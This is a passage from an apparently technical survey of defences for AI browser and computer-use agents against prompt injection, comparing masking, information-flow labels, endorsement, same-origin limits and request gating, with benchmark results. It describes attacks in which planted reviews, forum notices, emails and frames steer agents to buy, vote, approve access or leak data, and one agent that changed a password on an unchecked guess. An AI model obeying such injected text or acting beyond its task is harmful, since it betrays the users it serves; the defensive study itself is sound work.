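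| Site | Correctly hidden | Hidden unnecessarily | Left visible by mistake | Share of untrusted types missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

These are good results for a model that could not read the page's text, but masking's guarantee holds only if every label is right. On GitLab, the automatic rules would have left about one in ten types of untrusted content visible.

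Prismata never asks the owner for labels. To check its models' decisions, an expert labelled 20 pages by hand, taking about an hour for each. The expert would have allowed 98.7% of the elements that the best model left available. That model was also the most restrictive and withheld about 17% of the elements the expert would have allowed. All the pages were harmless, so the study did not measure what happens when someone attacks the labelling.

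Advertising code makes labelling even harder. When an advertiser's script adds a button to a page, the browser treats the button as the site's own. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, recorded which script created or changed each element on 1,270 real landing pages. The browser's usual method missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed, and 86% of the pages had at least one such element. These missed elements also weaken defences that hide frames from unrelated origins.

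Iqbal did not run Untrusted Content Masking or Prismata on these pages, so the 58.7% is not their error rate. An owner can, for example, label a whole advertising space without knowing what will appear there, but a script can also add content outside that space that the label may not cover.

Iqbal's system, INTACT, records scripts and trusts whatever the site's own servers and scripts deliver. If the shop stores and displays its reviews itself, INTACT treats a malicious review as the shop's own content, even though this is the kind of text the other two designs are meant to identify.

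### When a label is wrong

Nikolić and colleagues tested one labelling mistake by marking the issue description that contained the WASP injection as trusted. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 6%, compared with 17% without any defence and 8% with the defensive prompt. With so few attacks, the difference between 6% and 8% is not meaningful. An agent that reads the injection can still click anything on the page, so only the model's own resistance protects the user.

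If Prismata mislabels a review as the shop's own text, the agent may read an injection, but the action gate provides a second barrier and can still keep the password button disabled. The attacker can then use only the buttons that the task allows. For the kettle errand, those could still be enough to order the wrong kettle or too many.

Iqbal's INTACT addresses missed labels by preventing the model from reading a whole page while it chooses actions. It shows the model one element at a time, with the user's task and a short record of the steps chosen so far, so text in one element can cause an action only on that element. If a review contains an instruction to open the account settings, the model might try to click the review, but the surrounding software rejects this because plain text has no click function. INTACT also asks the user before it acts on anything from a third party.

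To test this, Iqbal told a model to obey injected instructions and placed attacks on copies of 1,091 real pages. A planner that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% led to a proposed action, which could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. Nearly all of these attacks were instructions to use the attacker's own button or text field, such as a "Continue" button that looked like the next step in a form.

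INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan each task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the ordinary planner. On 3.7% of tasks, an AI judge found the ordinary planner's choice of elements suitable but not INTACT's. Nobody carried out the plans, so this figure doesn't measure task completion. The judge also rated 10.0% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the ordinary planner's. INTACT would struggle to find the cheapest kettle, because the model never sees two elements together and so cannot compare their prices.

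### Free text and images

Many tasks involve text that doesn't fit a fixed type. A user might want to copy a customer's complaint into a report or find out what new feature someone requested in an issue. Untrusted Content Masking requires the user's approval in these cases. Prismata lets the agent read the text directly, which is more convenient but exposes the agent to any injection in it.

Masking covers untrusted images as well as text, so it protects an agent that works from screenshots. But the quarantined model receives only an element's visible text and some details about the element, so it cannot judge whether a customer's photo shows a cracked kettle. Prismata works with the text of the accessibility tree. Villa and colleagues do not claim that it protects against attacks in images, and an agent that also received ordinary screenshots would see whatever those images contained.

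### Fixing the use of an answer in advance

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness that remains in both designs even if every label is right. In Untrusted Content Masking, a typed answer goes back to the main model, and no rule limits how the model uses it. In Prismata, an injection in read-only text can push the agent towards any button the task allows.

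Their system, Secure-CUA, also masks the page, but the agent has to write a small program for its next action before it gets any answers. For the leaking kettle, the program might be:

```python
leaks = query(3, "Does this reviewer report a leak?", bool)
if leaks:
    emit(GoBack())
else:
    emit(Click("Add to Cart"))
```

A false answer can still make the agent go back or add a leaking kettle to the cart, but it can't cause anything else because the program contains no other actions. The agent then looks at the new masked page and writes another program, so it doesn't have to plan the whole task in advance.

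The model that finds the button on the screen also sees only the masked page. Choudhary and colleagues showed why this matters by attacking Foerster and colleagues' blind-planning design. A false notice on a forum made the agent downvote one post when the program's instruction was to upvote another. The attack worked in four of five runs.

Secure-CUA can handle free text without showing it to the agent. For example, a program can ask for the text of a complaint and type it into a named field, but the agent receives only a reference to the text. After the agent chooses the field, software inserts the words and keeps the field covered so the agent doesn't read them on the next screen. For questions about images, the quarantined model receives a screenshot with everything outside the relevant region blacked out.

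In 6,000 runs on 400 WebArena tasks, 47.6% of the agent's questions asked for free text. The share was more than three quarters on the shop's administration site, but about a quarter or less on the shop itself. An agent limited to typed answers might have managed by asking different questions, so these figures do not measure how many tasks it would have failed.

Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of tasks on average across Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for the blind-planning design. Results varied widely by model and site. Secure-CUA completed 20.4 percentage points more tasks than the unprotected agent with Gemini on the shop's administration site, but up to 13.4 points fewer with Opus 5 on one site. It used about 10% more tokens and took roughly three times as long.

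These runs measured only ability. Choudhary and colleagues support their security claim with a proof instead. The proof assumes that the labels cover everything an attacker controls and that the model finds the right button on a masked page. They wrote the labels by hand, with 18 entries for the forum and 123 for the shop's administration site.

They were also strict about what to hide, treating even the shop's product names, pictures and descriptions as untrusted. An agent looking for a kettle would see a page of covered products and would have to ask which ones were kettles.

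## Tracking untrusted data to reduce requests for approval

Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted text. For example, a user might point to an email and say, "Do everything on this list." Information-flow control reduces the need to ask for approval before each step. Software records which data could have influenced each action and involves the user only when an action breaks a rule about that influence.

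The technique is much older than AI agents. *SPA* (2026) traces it to two classical security models, Bell–LaPadula and Biba. Bell–LaPadula keeps sensitive data from people who aren't authorized to see it, and Biba is the model of trust that Prismata borrows.

### Labels and rules

Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. The confidentiality label marks it as public or secret, or, in a more detailed version, lists who may read it.

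Data derived from several sources takes the more restrictive label of each kind. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write this operation, the "join", as ⊔:

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

public ⊔ secret = secret

The join of two lists of readers is the set of people on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

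The agent's context, meaning everything the model has read during the task, also has labels. Because a model mixes all its input together, software can't easily tell which words shaped a particular output. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so every action the model proposes inherits the labels of the whole context. In the kettle errand, the context starts trusted because it contains only the user's request. It stays trusted while the agent reads the shop's own prices. Once the agent reads a single review, the context becomes untrusted, and so does every click that follows.

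Before an action runs, fixed code checks its labels against a rule. Two rules cover most cases. The *trusted action* rule allows a consequential action, such as placing an order, only if the agent chose it in a trusted context. The *permitted flow* rule allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it. The permitted flow rule alone would not stop prompt injection, since a malicious review could make the agent buy ten kettles without revealing any secret.

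In their tests, Costa and colleagues allowed most tools that send messages to run if they satisfied either rule. The reasoning is that if nothing untrusted has reached the context, the user's own request presumably calls for the disclosure.

The labels on a context can only get stricter, so an agent that has read one untrusted review would need permission for every consequential action until the end of the task. *APPA* (2026) identifies this as the reason such agents get stuck, and proposes doing the risky reading in a disposable copy of the agent. The copy's context becomes untrusted, but the copy returns only an answer in a fixed format, and the original agent continues as before. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids the problem by keeping untrusted data out of the context for as long as possible.

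### How FIDES hides data in variables

FIDES builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which uses a planner, a quarantined model and named variables. When a tool returns a result, software checks the label of each field. If reading a field would make the context's label stricter, the software stores the contents in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner sees the other fields normally.

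The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. For example, Costa and colleagues consider a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. In simplified form, the agent's steps would be:

```python
emails = read_emails(3)                      # untrusted text goes into variables
found = ask_quarantined(emails, "Is there a meeting request?", bool)
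inspect(found)                               # the planner reads only True or False
details = ask_quarantined(emails, "Extract the event details")
set_event(details)                           # the planner never reads the details
```

CaMeL writes all of this in advance, but FIDES's planner chooses each step after the previous one has finished, so it can skip the last two lines if `found` is false. As described earlier, planning this way uses many tokens in computer use.

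`inspect(found)` makes the context untrusted because an attacker could have influenced the answer. FIDES therefore adds a value's type to its label, so a rule can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer but reject untrusted free text. This prevents an attacker from giving the planner instructions through a malicious email, though Seip and colleagues argue that even one bit can be enough to make the planner take the wrong branch.

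The planner may also inspect a whole email if it needs to. The context then becomes untrusted, and the rules restrict what the agent can do next.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The unprotected agent carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks. FIDES without rules still carried out 21, because the planner sometimes inspected a variable that contained an injection and then followed the injected instructions. With the rules on, FIDES carried out none. An ordinary agent with the same rules also carried out none, but it completed far fewer of the users' tasks. In the banking tests, the rules reduced the ordinary agent's completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% and FIDES's from 65.0% to 52.5%. Variables therefore add little to the security guarantee, but they let the agent complete more tasks under the rules.

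The zero result depends on how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels necessarily covered every attack in the benchmark. The rules also checked only whether the agent had decided to call a tool in a trusted context, not whether the values it passed were trusted, so they would not stop a data-flow attack that changes the account number on a bill. Costa and colleagues describe a stricter version that also checks the values, but it would block or interrupt more legitimate payments.

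Microsoft made FIDES available to developers in May 2026 by adding it to its Agent Framework, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

### Measuring autonomy

In these tests, an action that broke a rule failed. A real product could instead ask the user to approve the action, so the number of requests matters as well as the number of completed tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposed two ways to measure this.

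Let τᵢ be the sequence of actions the agent takes on task i, and let v(τᵢ) be the number of times it needs a human. The first measure, human-in-the-loop (HITL) load, adds up these interventions over all completed tasks:

HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), over every completed task i

The second, TCR@k, is the task completion rate with at most k interventions per task. For n tasks,

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

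Suppose an agent attempts five tasks. It completes two without help, one with a single approval and one with ten approvals, and it fails the fifth. Its HITL load is 11. Its TCR@0 is 40%, its TCR@1 is 60%, and its TCR@∞, with unlimited interventions, is 80%.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated how much protection reduces task completion because they compared a protected agent at k = 0 (no interventions) with an unprotected one at k = ∞ (unlimited interventions). In their own AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini, that comparison puts FIDES 12.4 percentage points behind, with 50.1% of tasks completed against the unprotected agent's 62.5%. When both agents had the same limit, FIDES completed more tasks, with 50.1% against 24.3% at k = 0 and 64.3% against 62.5% at k = ∞.

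This correction assumes that a user without such protection would insist on approving every consequential action, as some coding assistants require for anything beyond reading data. A user could instead let the unprotected agent run freely. It would complete the same 62.5% with no interventions, but it could be hijacked. For a user who accepts that risk, the original comparison is the relevant one. Accepting the risk is more reasonable with a model like Opus 5 than it was with o3-mini.

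HITL load has its own weaknesses. It excludes failed tasks, although Kolluri and colleagues observed that in most of them the agent kept attempting actions that broke the rules. A real user would have seen some of the resulting approval requests before giving up. An agent can also achieve a low load by completing only easy tasks, so the load should be reported with the completion rate. Finally, the metric counts reading a long email and approving a single calendar entry as one intervention each.

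### Planning around the rules

FIDES enforces rules that its planner isn't given, so the planner may read an untrusted message unnecessarily early on and then need approval to finish its task. Prudentia, a system by Kolluri and colleagues, keeps FIDES's enforcement but gives the planner the rules.

Each tool's description states which rule applies to it. The planner can also tell whether its context is still trusted. Before it reads a variable, it must write a short plan that explains why the quarantined model isn't enough and lists the consequential actions that will follow. It can then take those actions first, or find a way to avoid reading the variable.

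If the planner must read the variable, it can read the text and let its context become untrusted, after which the user has to approve each consequential action. Or it can ask the user to *endorse* the text. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines endorsement as allowing less trusted data to influence protected decisions. Once the user endorses the text, the software relabels it as trusted, and the agent can act on it without further approval.

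Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless but untrusted email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a consequential action. Endorsing the email takes one intervention, while approving the actions takes ten. Endorsement isn't always the better choice, though:

| Consequential actions after reading | Interventions without endorsement | Interventions with endorsement | Prudentia's instructions |
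|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Read without endorsement |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Read without endorsement |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | Ask for endorsement |

In one run, a user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. Prudentia determined that neither request needed a consequential action, so it read the calendar entries and the email without asking for endorsement and finished with no interventions.

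In that run, the mailbox held two plausible emails, one from the service's own domain and one from an AOL address. The agent took the link from the first, but the rules would also have let it give the user a link from the second, because they treat a reply to the user as harmless. Similarly, Costa and colleagues do not try to block injections that only change the text of an answer, such as one that makes a travel assistant praise a particular hotel. They suggest the interface could display the untrusted label beside such text.

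### The risk of a single endorsement

To approve an action, the user looks at one specific step, such as sending a named file to a named address, but endorsing an email requires the user to predict what the agent will do after reading it.

Suppose the to-do list has nine genuine items and a tenth added by an attacker: "Send the supplier contract to our new accountant", followed by an address. This looks like ordinary office work, so a busy user may approve the whole list, and the agent can then send the contract without asking again. With separate approvals, the user would at least see the address on its own, though it might be the tenth request in a row.

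Endorsement can also weaken the protection of private data. In the rules that Kolluri and colleagues took from FIDES, a trusted context is enough to permit most messages, even if the recipient isn't on the list of people allowed to read the data. Endorsing the email keeps the context trusted, so it can allow a disclosure that the permitted flow rule would otherwise have stopped. The effect could be much like *declassification*, the general release of private data. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately gave Prudentia no option to ask for declassification, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation.

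Which option is safer depends on whether the user is more likely to overlook a malicious line in the email or a malicious action among the requests. Kolluri and colleagues did not test this with people. A mistaken endorsement also has wider consequences than a mistaken approval, because it lets the text influence everything the agent does for the rest of the task instead of permitting a single action. It would be safer to endorse only the part of the email that the agent needs, or to keep asking for approval of payments and messages to new recipients, though this would require a few more interventions.

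Attackers could also manipulate the approval request, for instance by placing the malicious line where the user is unlikely to look. Fixed code decides when Prudentia must request approval, so an attacker can't suppress the request, but Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of a trustworthy display to future work.

Seip and colleagues remove the person from this step. In their system, SA-CUA, a component that has never seen the untrusted value works out from trusted sources what the value should be, and fixed code then checks whether the two match. For example, a user might want a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name `termcolor` in a forum post. Asking another model whether the name is right would be risky, because an attacker could replace the name with text that persuades the model to approve it. Instead, a planner lists suitable packages from its own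 knowledge before seeing the post, and the code checks whether the name is on the list. An attacker can make the check fail, and might still be able to choose among the entries if there are several, but can't get a name through that isn't on the list.

On a version of RedTeamCUA, a benchmark that combines websites with desktop programs, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks with the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and no attack against it succeeded. The blind-planning design of Foerster and colleagues completed 18.5%. However, this kind of endorsement needs an independent source for the expected value. A to-do list emailed by a colleague usually has no such source, because the email is the only record of what the colleague wants.

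### Results on AgentDojo

Kolluri and colleagues compared the agents Basic, Basic-IFC, FIDES and Prudentia. Basic does not track data and needs approval for every consequential action. Basic-IFC behaves the same way but uses labels to decide which of those actions need approval. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Model | Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@∞ | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Basic | 24.3% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
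| o3-mini | Basic-IFC | 35.5% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 50.1% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 59.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | Basic | 32.8% | 70.1% | 48.6 |
| o4-mini | Basic-IFC | 42.5% | 70.1% | 34.6 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 53.2% | 75.7% | 36.8 |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 59.4% | 73.2% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | Basic-IFC | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
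| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Labels alone can reduce requests for approval. With o3-mini, Basic-IFC completed the same share of tasks as Basic with a third fewer interventions, because it didn't need approval for actions that the labels showed untrusted data could not have influenced.

With o4-mini, Prudentia had a HITL load of 19.2, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Its task completion rate was 2.5 percentage points lower, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

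The result was clearest with GPT-5. With Prudentia, the gap between its TCR@0 and TCR@∞ was 7.3 percentage points, or about seven of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The HITL load was also 7.3, so each task that needed a human needed about one intervention. With FIDES, about 21 tasks needed a human, and they averaged two interventions each. One would expect this difference if Prudentia avoids reading untrusted text when it can and asks for a single endorsement when it can't.

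The approach seems to need a model that plans well. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia did worse than FIDES on both measures, with a TCR@0 of 42.5% against 50.3% and a load of 23.8 against 7.8. FIDES's load was low partly because it completed only 56.3% of tasks even with unlimited help. All four models are well behind current ones, which may follow Prudentia's long instructions even better.

Those instructions and the extra planning steps also cost money. An average banking task with GPT-4o cost about 0.4 cents with Basic-IFC, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia. The extra cost is trivial if it saves a person from reading an approval request, but it would matter more in computer use, where every step is already expensive.

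These experiments involved no human approvers. The researchers ran the agents without attacks, counted the actions that broke a rule, and assumed that a person would have approved them. They also assumed that a person would stop any malicious action that reached the approval stage. The results therefore measure how often an agent would ask for approval, but not how well people would respond.

### From tool calls to web pages

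Kolluri and colleagues ran Prudentia on WASP's copies of GitLab and Reddit, a test closer to computer use than AgentDojo. The agent read each page as an accessibility tree in which software had replaced untrusted text with variables. It could click, type or open a new address only in a trusted context.

Across 84 test cases, attackers diverted the Basic agent in 14.6 to 29.2% of cases on GitLab and 36.1 to 61.1% on Reddit, depending on the model. They never diverted Prudentia. Basic needed an average of 1.0 to 3.65 interventions per task, and Prudentia needed none. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as Basic with every model, since the injected text could no longer divert it.

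These results are good, but the test was easy. The 84 cases use only two harmless tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to read what a stranger wrote. The researchers had also labelled the pages strictly and in advance. In the example they print, even the forum's name and the heading "Comments" were hidden from the agent, but it could see the "Upvote" button, which was all it needed. An agent choosing a kettle by its reviews would have had to reveal some of the hidden text or ask for help.

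*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is difficult to extend data tracking to real websites. Clicks are ambiguous, and the software has little to base its labels on. A page's only built-in label is the site's address, but a shop's site may contain its own text, strangers' reviews and the user's private details.

In their system, SPIDES, the operators of trusted sites add integrity and confidentiality labels to the elements of their pages. The user keeps a list of these sites, and the software treats everything from other sites as untrusted. It also treats any click, form submission or page visit directed at a trusted site as consequential, since the user may have an account there. If untrusted data has influenced such an action, the user has to approve it.

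Unlike the masking designs, SPIDES also tracks secrets. On a shop page, for example, it hides the saved card details until the agent asks to see them. After that, the agent may send data only to the shop unless the user approves an exception. If an advertisement then led the agent to another site, the agent couldn't type the card details into a form there unless the user approved.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites they built, with 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks. They let the attacker dictate the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted content, so the model's training could not help stop the attacks. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 4.6 to 6.8% succeeded against Untrusted Content Masking. Across five models, SPIDES completed 67.1 to 86.1% of the harmless tasks. It also completed more tasks than Untrusted Content Masking when the researchers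 held both to the same security standard and allowed up to eight approvals per task.

SPIDES depends heavily on correct labels, which it had in this test. On a trusted site, it treats any element without a label as trusted and public, so if the operator forgets to label the reviews, the agent will read them. SA-CUA instead covers the whole screen and reveals only what a rule identifies as trusted, so a missing rule hides a harmless button rather than showing the agent an attack. When Seip and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B do the labelling, their method left no untrusted free text visible, while Untrusted Content Masking left 44.1% of it visible.

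### Mistakes that follow the rules

Correct labels don't prevent an agent from making mistakes, and hiding data from it can cause them. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted the password changed if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. Costa and colleagues found that the agent assumed a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without checking the description. AgentDojo counted this as a success, and no rule blocked the change, because the agent had read only trusted data.

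Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* offers the rule of thumb that an agent can do by mistake anything it can do at a user's request. Kolluri and colleagues accept that data tracking can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks. If the agent orders the kettle twice, both orders come from a trusted context and pass the check. An agent that asked before every purchase would give the user a chance to notice the second order.

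## Limiting which sites and requests the agent can reach

Data tracking needs correct labels inside each page, and few pages have them. But browsers already keep one website's data away from another's without help from the site's owner. Some designs extend this separation to agents, so that a hijacked or mistaken agent can reach only a few sites or send them only certain requests.

### How an agent gets around the same-origin policy

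Suppose a user has a bank's site open in one tab and a malicious page in another. The same-origin policy stops the malicious page's scripts (the programs that run inside a page) from reading the bank's page. To apply it, the browser compares origins. The origin of a page w is

o(w) = (scheme, host, port)

A page's origin is the combination of its scheme (the protocol, such as http or https), its host (the server's name) and its port (a numbered channel on that server). A script on one page can read data from another only if both pages have the same origin. The http and https versions of a page therefore have different origins, and a shop's catalogue and checkout may too.

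The same-origin policy restricts automatic transfers by scripts. It doesn't stop a person from copying an account number from the bank's page and pasting it into another site. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that an agent can make the same transfer automatically. It reads the bank's page as the user would, keeps the text in its history, and can type it into the next site. No script moves the text between sites, so the browser doesn't block the transfer, and the user may not know about it.

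This can happen without an attacker. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a page contains a frame that displays another site's page. The user asks the agent to summarise the outer page and enter the summary in a text box on the same page. If the agent includes what it sees in the frame, the outer site receives text that its own scripts could not have read.

An attacker can also use the agent to act on another site. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes a user who asks only for a summary of a page. Text planted on that page leads the agent to a consent screen on a second site, where it approves access the user never mentioned. A defence that only checks for copied data would probably miss this, because the agent copies nothing.

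Wang and colleagues tested five browsers and six models and found unauthorised transfers between sites throughout. Their defence, SOPGuard, labels whatever the agent reads with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes it to a page from a different origin. On their own benchmark, SOPGuard reduced unauthorised transfers to zero. Across that benchmark and three others, it increased running time by 2.07 to 5.79% without significantly reducing task completion.

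The drawback is that SOPGuard also requires approval for transfers that the task needs. In an example from Zverev and colleagues, the agent has to copy a product's name from one site to another. SPIDES, which tracks secrecy and trust as well as origin, needed no approval for this in 21 runs.

The security company Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. An agent that has not yet read any site can send requests anywhere. Once it has read one site, it can send requests only to that site, and after reading two it can send none, because nobody can tell which site influenced its output. The kettle errand would work at a single shop, but if the agent compared prices at two shops, it could no longer order from either.

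### What seven browsers allowed

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, University of Washington, 2026) compares seven browsers with built-in or added agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner built test websites and tried each agent by hand in late January and early February 2026. The table shows some of their results and lists ChatGPT Atlas twice because its Agent Mode behaves differently.

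| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads other sites' tabs | Reads masked passwords | Types text when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, when logged in | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission |
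| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The agents in the first four rows can both read another site's frame and type into the page, which is enough to move data between sites. Firefox is at the other extreme. When the user clicks "Summarize page", it sends the agent only the text of the outer page. A hijacked agent could therefore do very little, but the agent also can't carry out tasks such as ordering a kettle.

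The tests recorded what each agent did, but some agents may have been able to do more. Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked the agents to follow whatever instructions a page contained, as a crude stand-in for prompt injection. Atlas in Agent Mode did so, while Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini refused. Those refusals came from the models' training or instructions, so better-written text might have overcome them.

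Using Atlas in Agent Mode, the researchers showed that a page could steal the contents of a frame from another site, and that a frame could steal the contents of the page around it. Theft by the frame is more worrying for ordinary browsing, because pages with private information often show advertisements in frames, whereas sensitive sites usually prevent other sites from framing them.

The other three agents in the top half of the table met the conditions for the same attack, but the researchers had no working injection for them and did not try to develop sophisticated ones. OpenAI declined their report on Atlas because it did not include a complete prompt-injection attack. The lack of complete attacks limits what they demonstrated, but it does not undermine their main point that the separation between sites in these browsers is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection. The results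 for Opus 5 indicate that models have become more resistant since early 2026, but this separation did not depend on a model before agents arrived.

Claude for Chrome could also run JavaScript inside another site's frame, because it is a browser extension with access to every site. It did so when the researchers asked, so an attacker who hijacked it could do more than click and type.

An agent's memory can also combine information from different sites. In tests, Comet correctly listed the animals that a fictional Alice liked by combining pages the researchers had visited. In the same way, an agent might remember a false telephone number for a bank from a phishing page and later give it to a user who asks how to contact that bank. This requires no injected instruction, and limiting where the agent may click would not prevent it, because the user makes the call.

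The paper recommends that users avoid these browsers for now. In their FAQ, updated in April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead advise caution and particularly warn against Claude for Chrome.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google had already designed a limit of this kind for Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two lists of origins that Chrome keeps for each session. The agent can read pages from *read-only* origins, and it can also click and type on *read-writable* ones. For a version of the kettle errand in which the user wants a well-reviewed model, the lists might work out like this:

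| Origin | List | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | Read-writable | Read, click and type |
| A product-testing magazine | Read-only | Read |
| An advertiser's frame on the shop's page | Neither | Nothing, and the model doesn't see the frame |
| The user's webmail | Neither | Nothing |

If a malicious review contained instructions to search the user's email for another credit card, the browser would block the agent from opening the mailbox. The agent could still copy text from the magazine to the shop, because data can flow from any listed origin to any read-writable one. The lists therefore restrict where a leak can start and end, but do not track individual pieces of data as SPIDES does.

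The main model proposes which origins to use, and a separate *gating function* decides whether they are relevant to the task. The gating function never receives untrusted web content, so a page can't give it instructions directly. A variant of Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a model that vets the agent's actions, checks each move to a new origin before it happens, whether the agent or a page initiates it.

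Just opening a page can leak data because the browser sends the page's address to the server, and an agent could write private text into that address. Chrome's design therefore includes a fixed check that restricts the addresses the model writes to known, public ones.

The browser can enforce the lists with fixed code, but deciding which origins belong on them requires judging relevance. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that Google has not explained how Chrome determines relevance or how well its method withstands malicious input. Shielding the gating function helps, but the main model has read the pages and proposes the origins, so an attacker can still influence which ones it proposes. A vague task makes this easier, because a dishonest shop is as relevant as an honest one when the user asks for the cheapest kettle from any shop.

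According to Parker, the first version of this system was simpler than the design and tracked only the read-writable list. Google launched Chrome's agent feature, auto browse, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome at about that time and found that Gemini read frames from other sites, as one would expect if Chrome did not yet limit reading separately.

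More detail comes from source code published by Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Chrome is based. When the agent is about to move to another page, the browser goes through these checks:

1. It applies any rule set by the user's employer, then a fixed list of allowed and blocked moves.
2. If neither settles the matter, it allows a move within the same origin.
3. For a different origin, it checks a list of sensitive sites, unless the user has already confirmed that origin.
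4. If the site isn't sensitive and is already on the session's allowed list, the move goes ahead.
5. If the site isn't sensitive but is new, the result depends on a setting that makes the browser seek confirmation from the user or from Google's server.

In the default settings Chromium published with this code, the last of these confirmations is off, so the agent can move to a new, non-sensitive site without it. Sensitive sites do require the user's approval by default. According to Chromium's comments, another default lets some of the agent's own commands add an origin to the allowed list. A shopping site would probably not count as sensitive, even if it had saved the user's card.

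These defaults come from one revision of the code, and copies of Chrome may differ because Google can change such settings remotely. Google's servers may also check an origin before the browser receives a command to open it. The revision has a setting that hides other sites' frames in screenshots, but it is part of a screenshot method that is off by default.

Google's later statements show that Chrome restricts where its agent can go, but not whether it now runs the full design with both lists. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) said that the team was tuning the layers of protection using experience from auto browse. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) said that Chrome limits the agent to origins strictly relevant to its task, but didn't mention a separate read-only list.

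### Following one click to its request

Limiting an agent by origin is coarse, because an agent that may click on a shop's site to search for a kettle can also change the delivery address or close the account. *ceLLMate* proposes a finer limit on the requests that the browser sends to the site's server, since a click that changes something on a website normally triggers one. Unlike `click(340, 512)`, a request to the server's address for placing orders has a fixed meaning.

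Checking requests also catches an agent whether it opens a forbidden site with its navigation command or by clicking a link. In a preliminary test, the researchers stopped an agent from opening a particular site with its navigation command, but the agent reached the site by searching for it and clicking the result.

To interpret requests, ceLLMate needs an *agent sitemap*, a file in which the site's developers list the requests that matter for security and name what each one does. A separate set of rules then allows, denies or attaches conditions to each named action. A simplified version of one entry and its rule, based on an example for Amazon, looks like this:

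```
request:   POST to the shop's place-order address
action:    PlaceOrder
value:     totalAmount, read from the order summary
rule:      allow if totalAmount <= 50
```

POST is the type of request that browsers use to submit something. Suppose the agent has put a $46 kettle in the cart, the user has set a limit of $50, and the agent clicks "Place order":

1. The browser prepares the request, and ceLLMate, which runs as a Chrome extension, intercepts it.
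2. The extension looks up the request's type and address in the sitemap and finds `PlaceOrder`.
3. The request doesn't contain the total, so the extension uses the figure it last read from the order summary on the checkout page.
4. It compares the figure with the limit. Because 46 is below 50, the request goes to the shop.

If an injection had made the agent add a second kettle, the total would be $92 and the browser would not send the order. No model is involved in this decision, so it would be the same even if the agent misidentified what it was clicking.

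When a price is missing, ceLLMate takes it from one specified element of the page, whereas COBRA has a model read it from the screen. An advertisement elsewhere on the page therefore can't give ceLLMate a false total. However, the agent could change the quantity and press the button before the page updates the total. The researchers reduced this risk by slowing the agent's actions.

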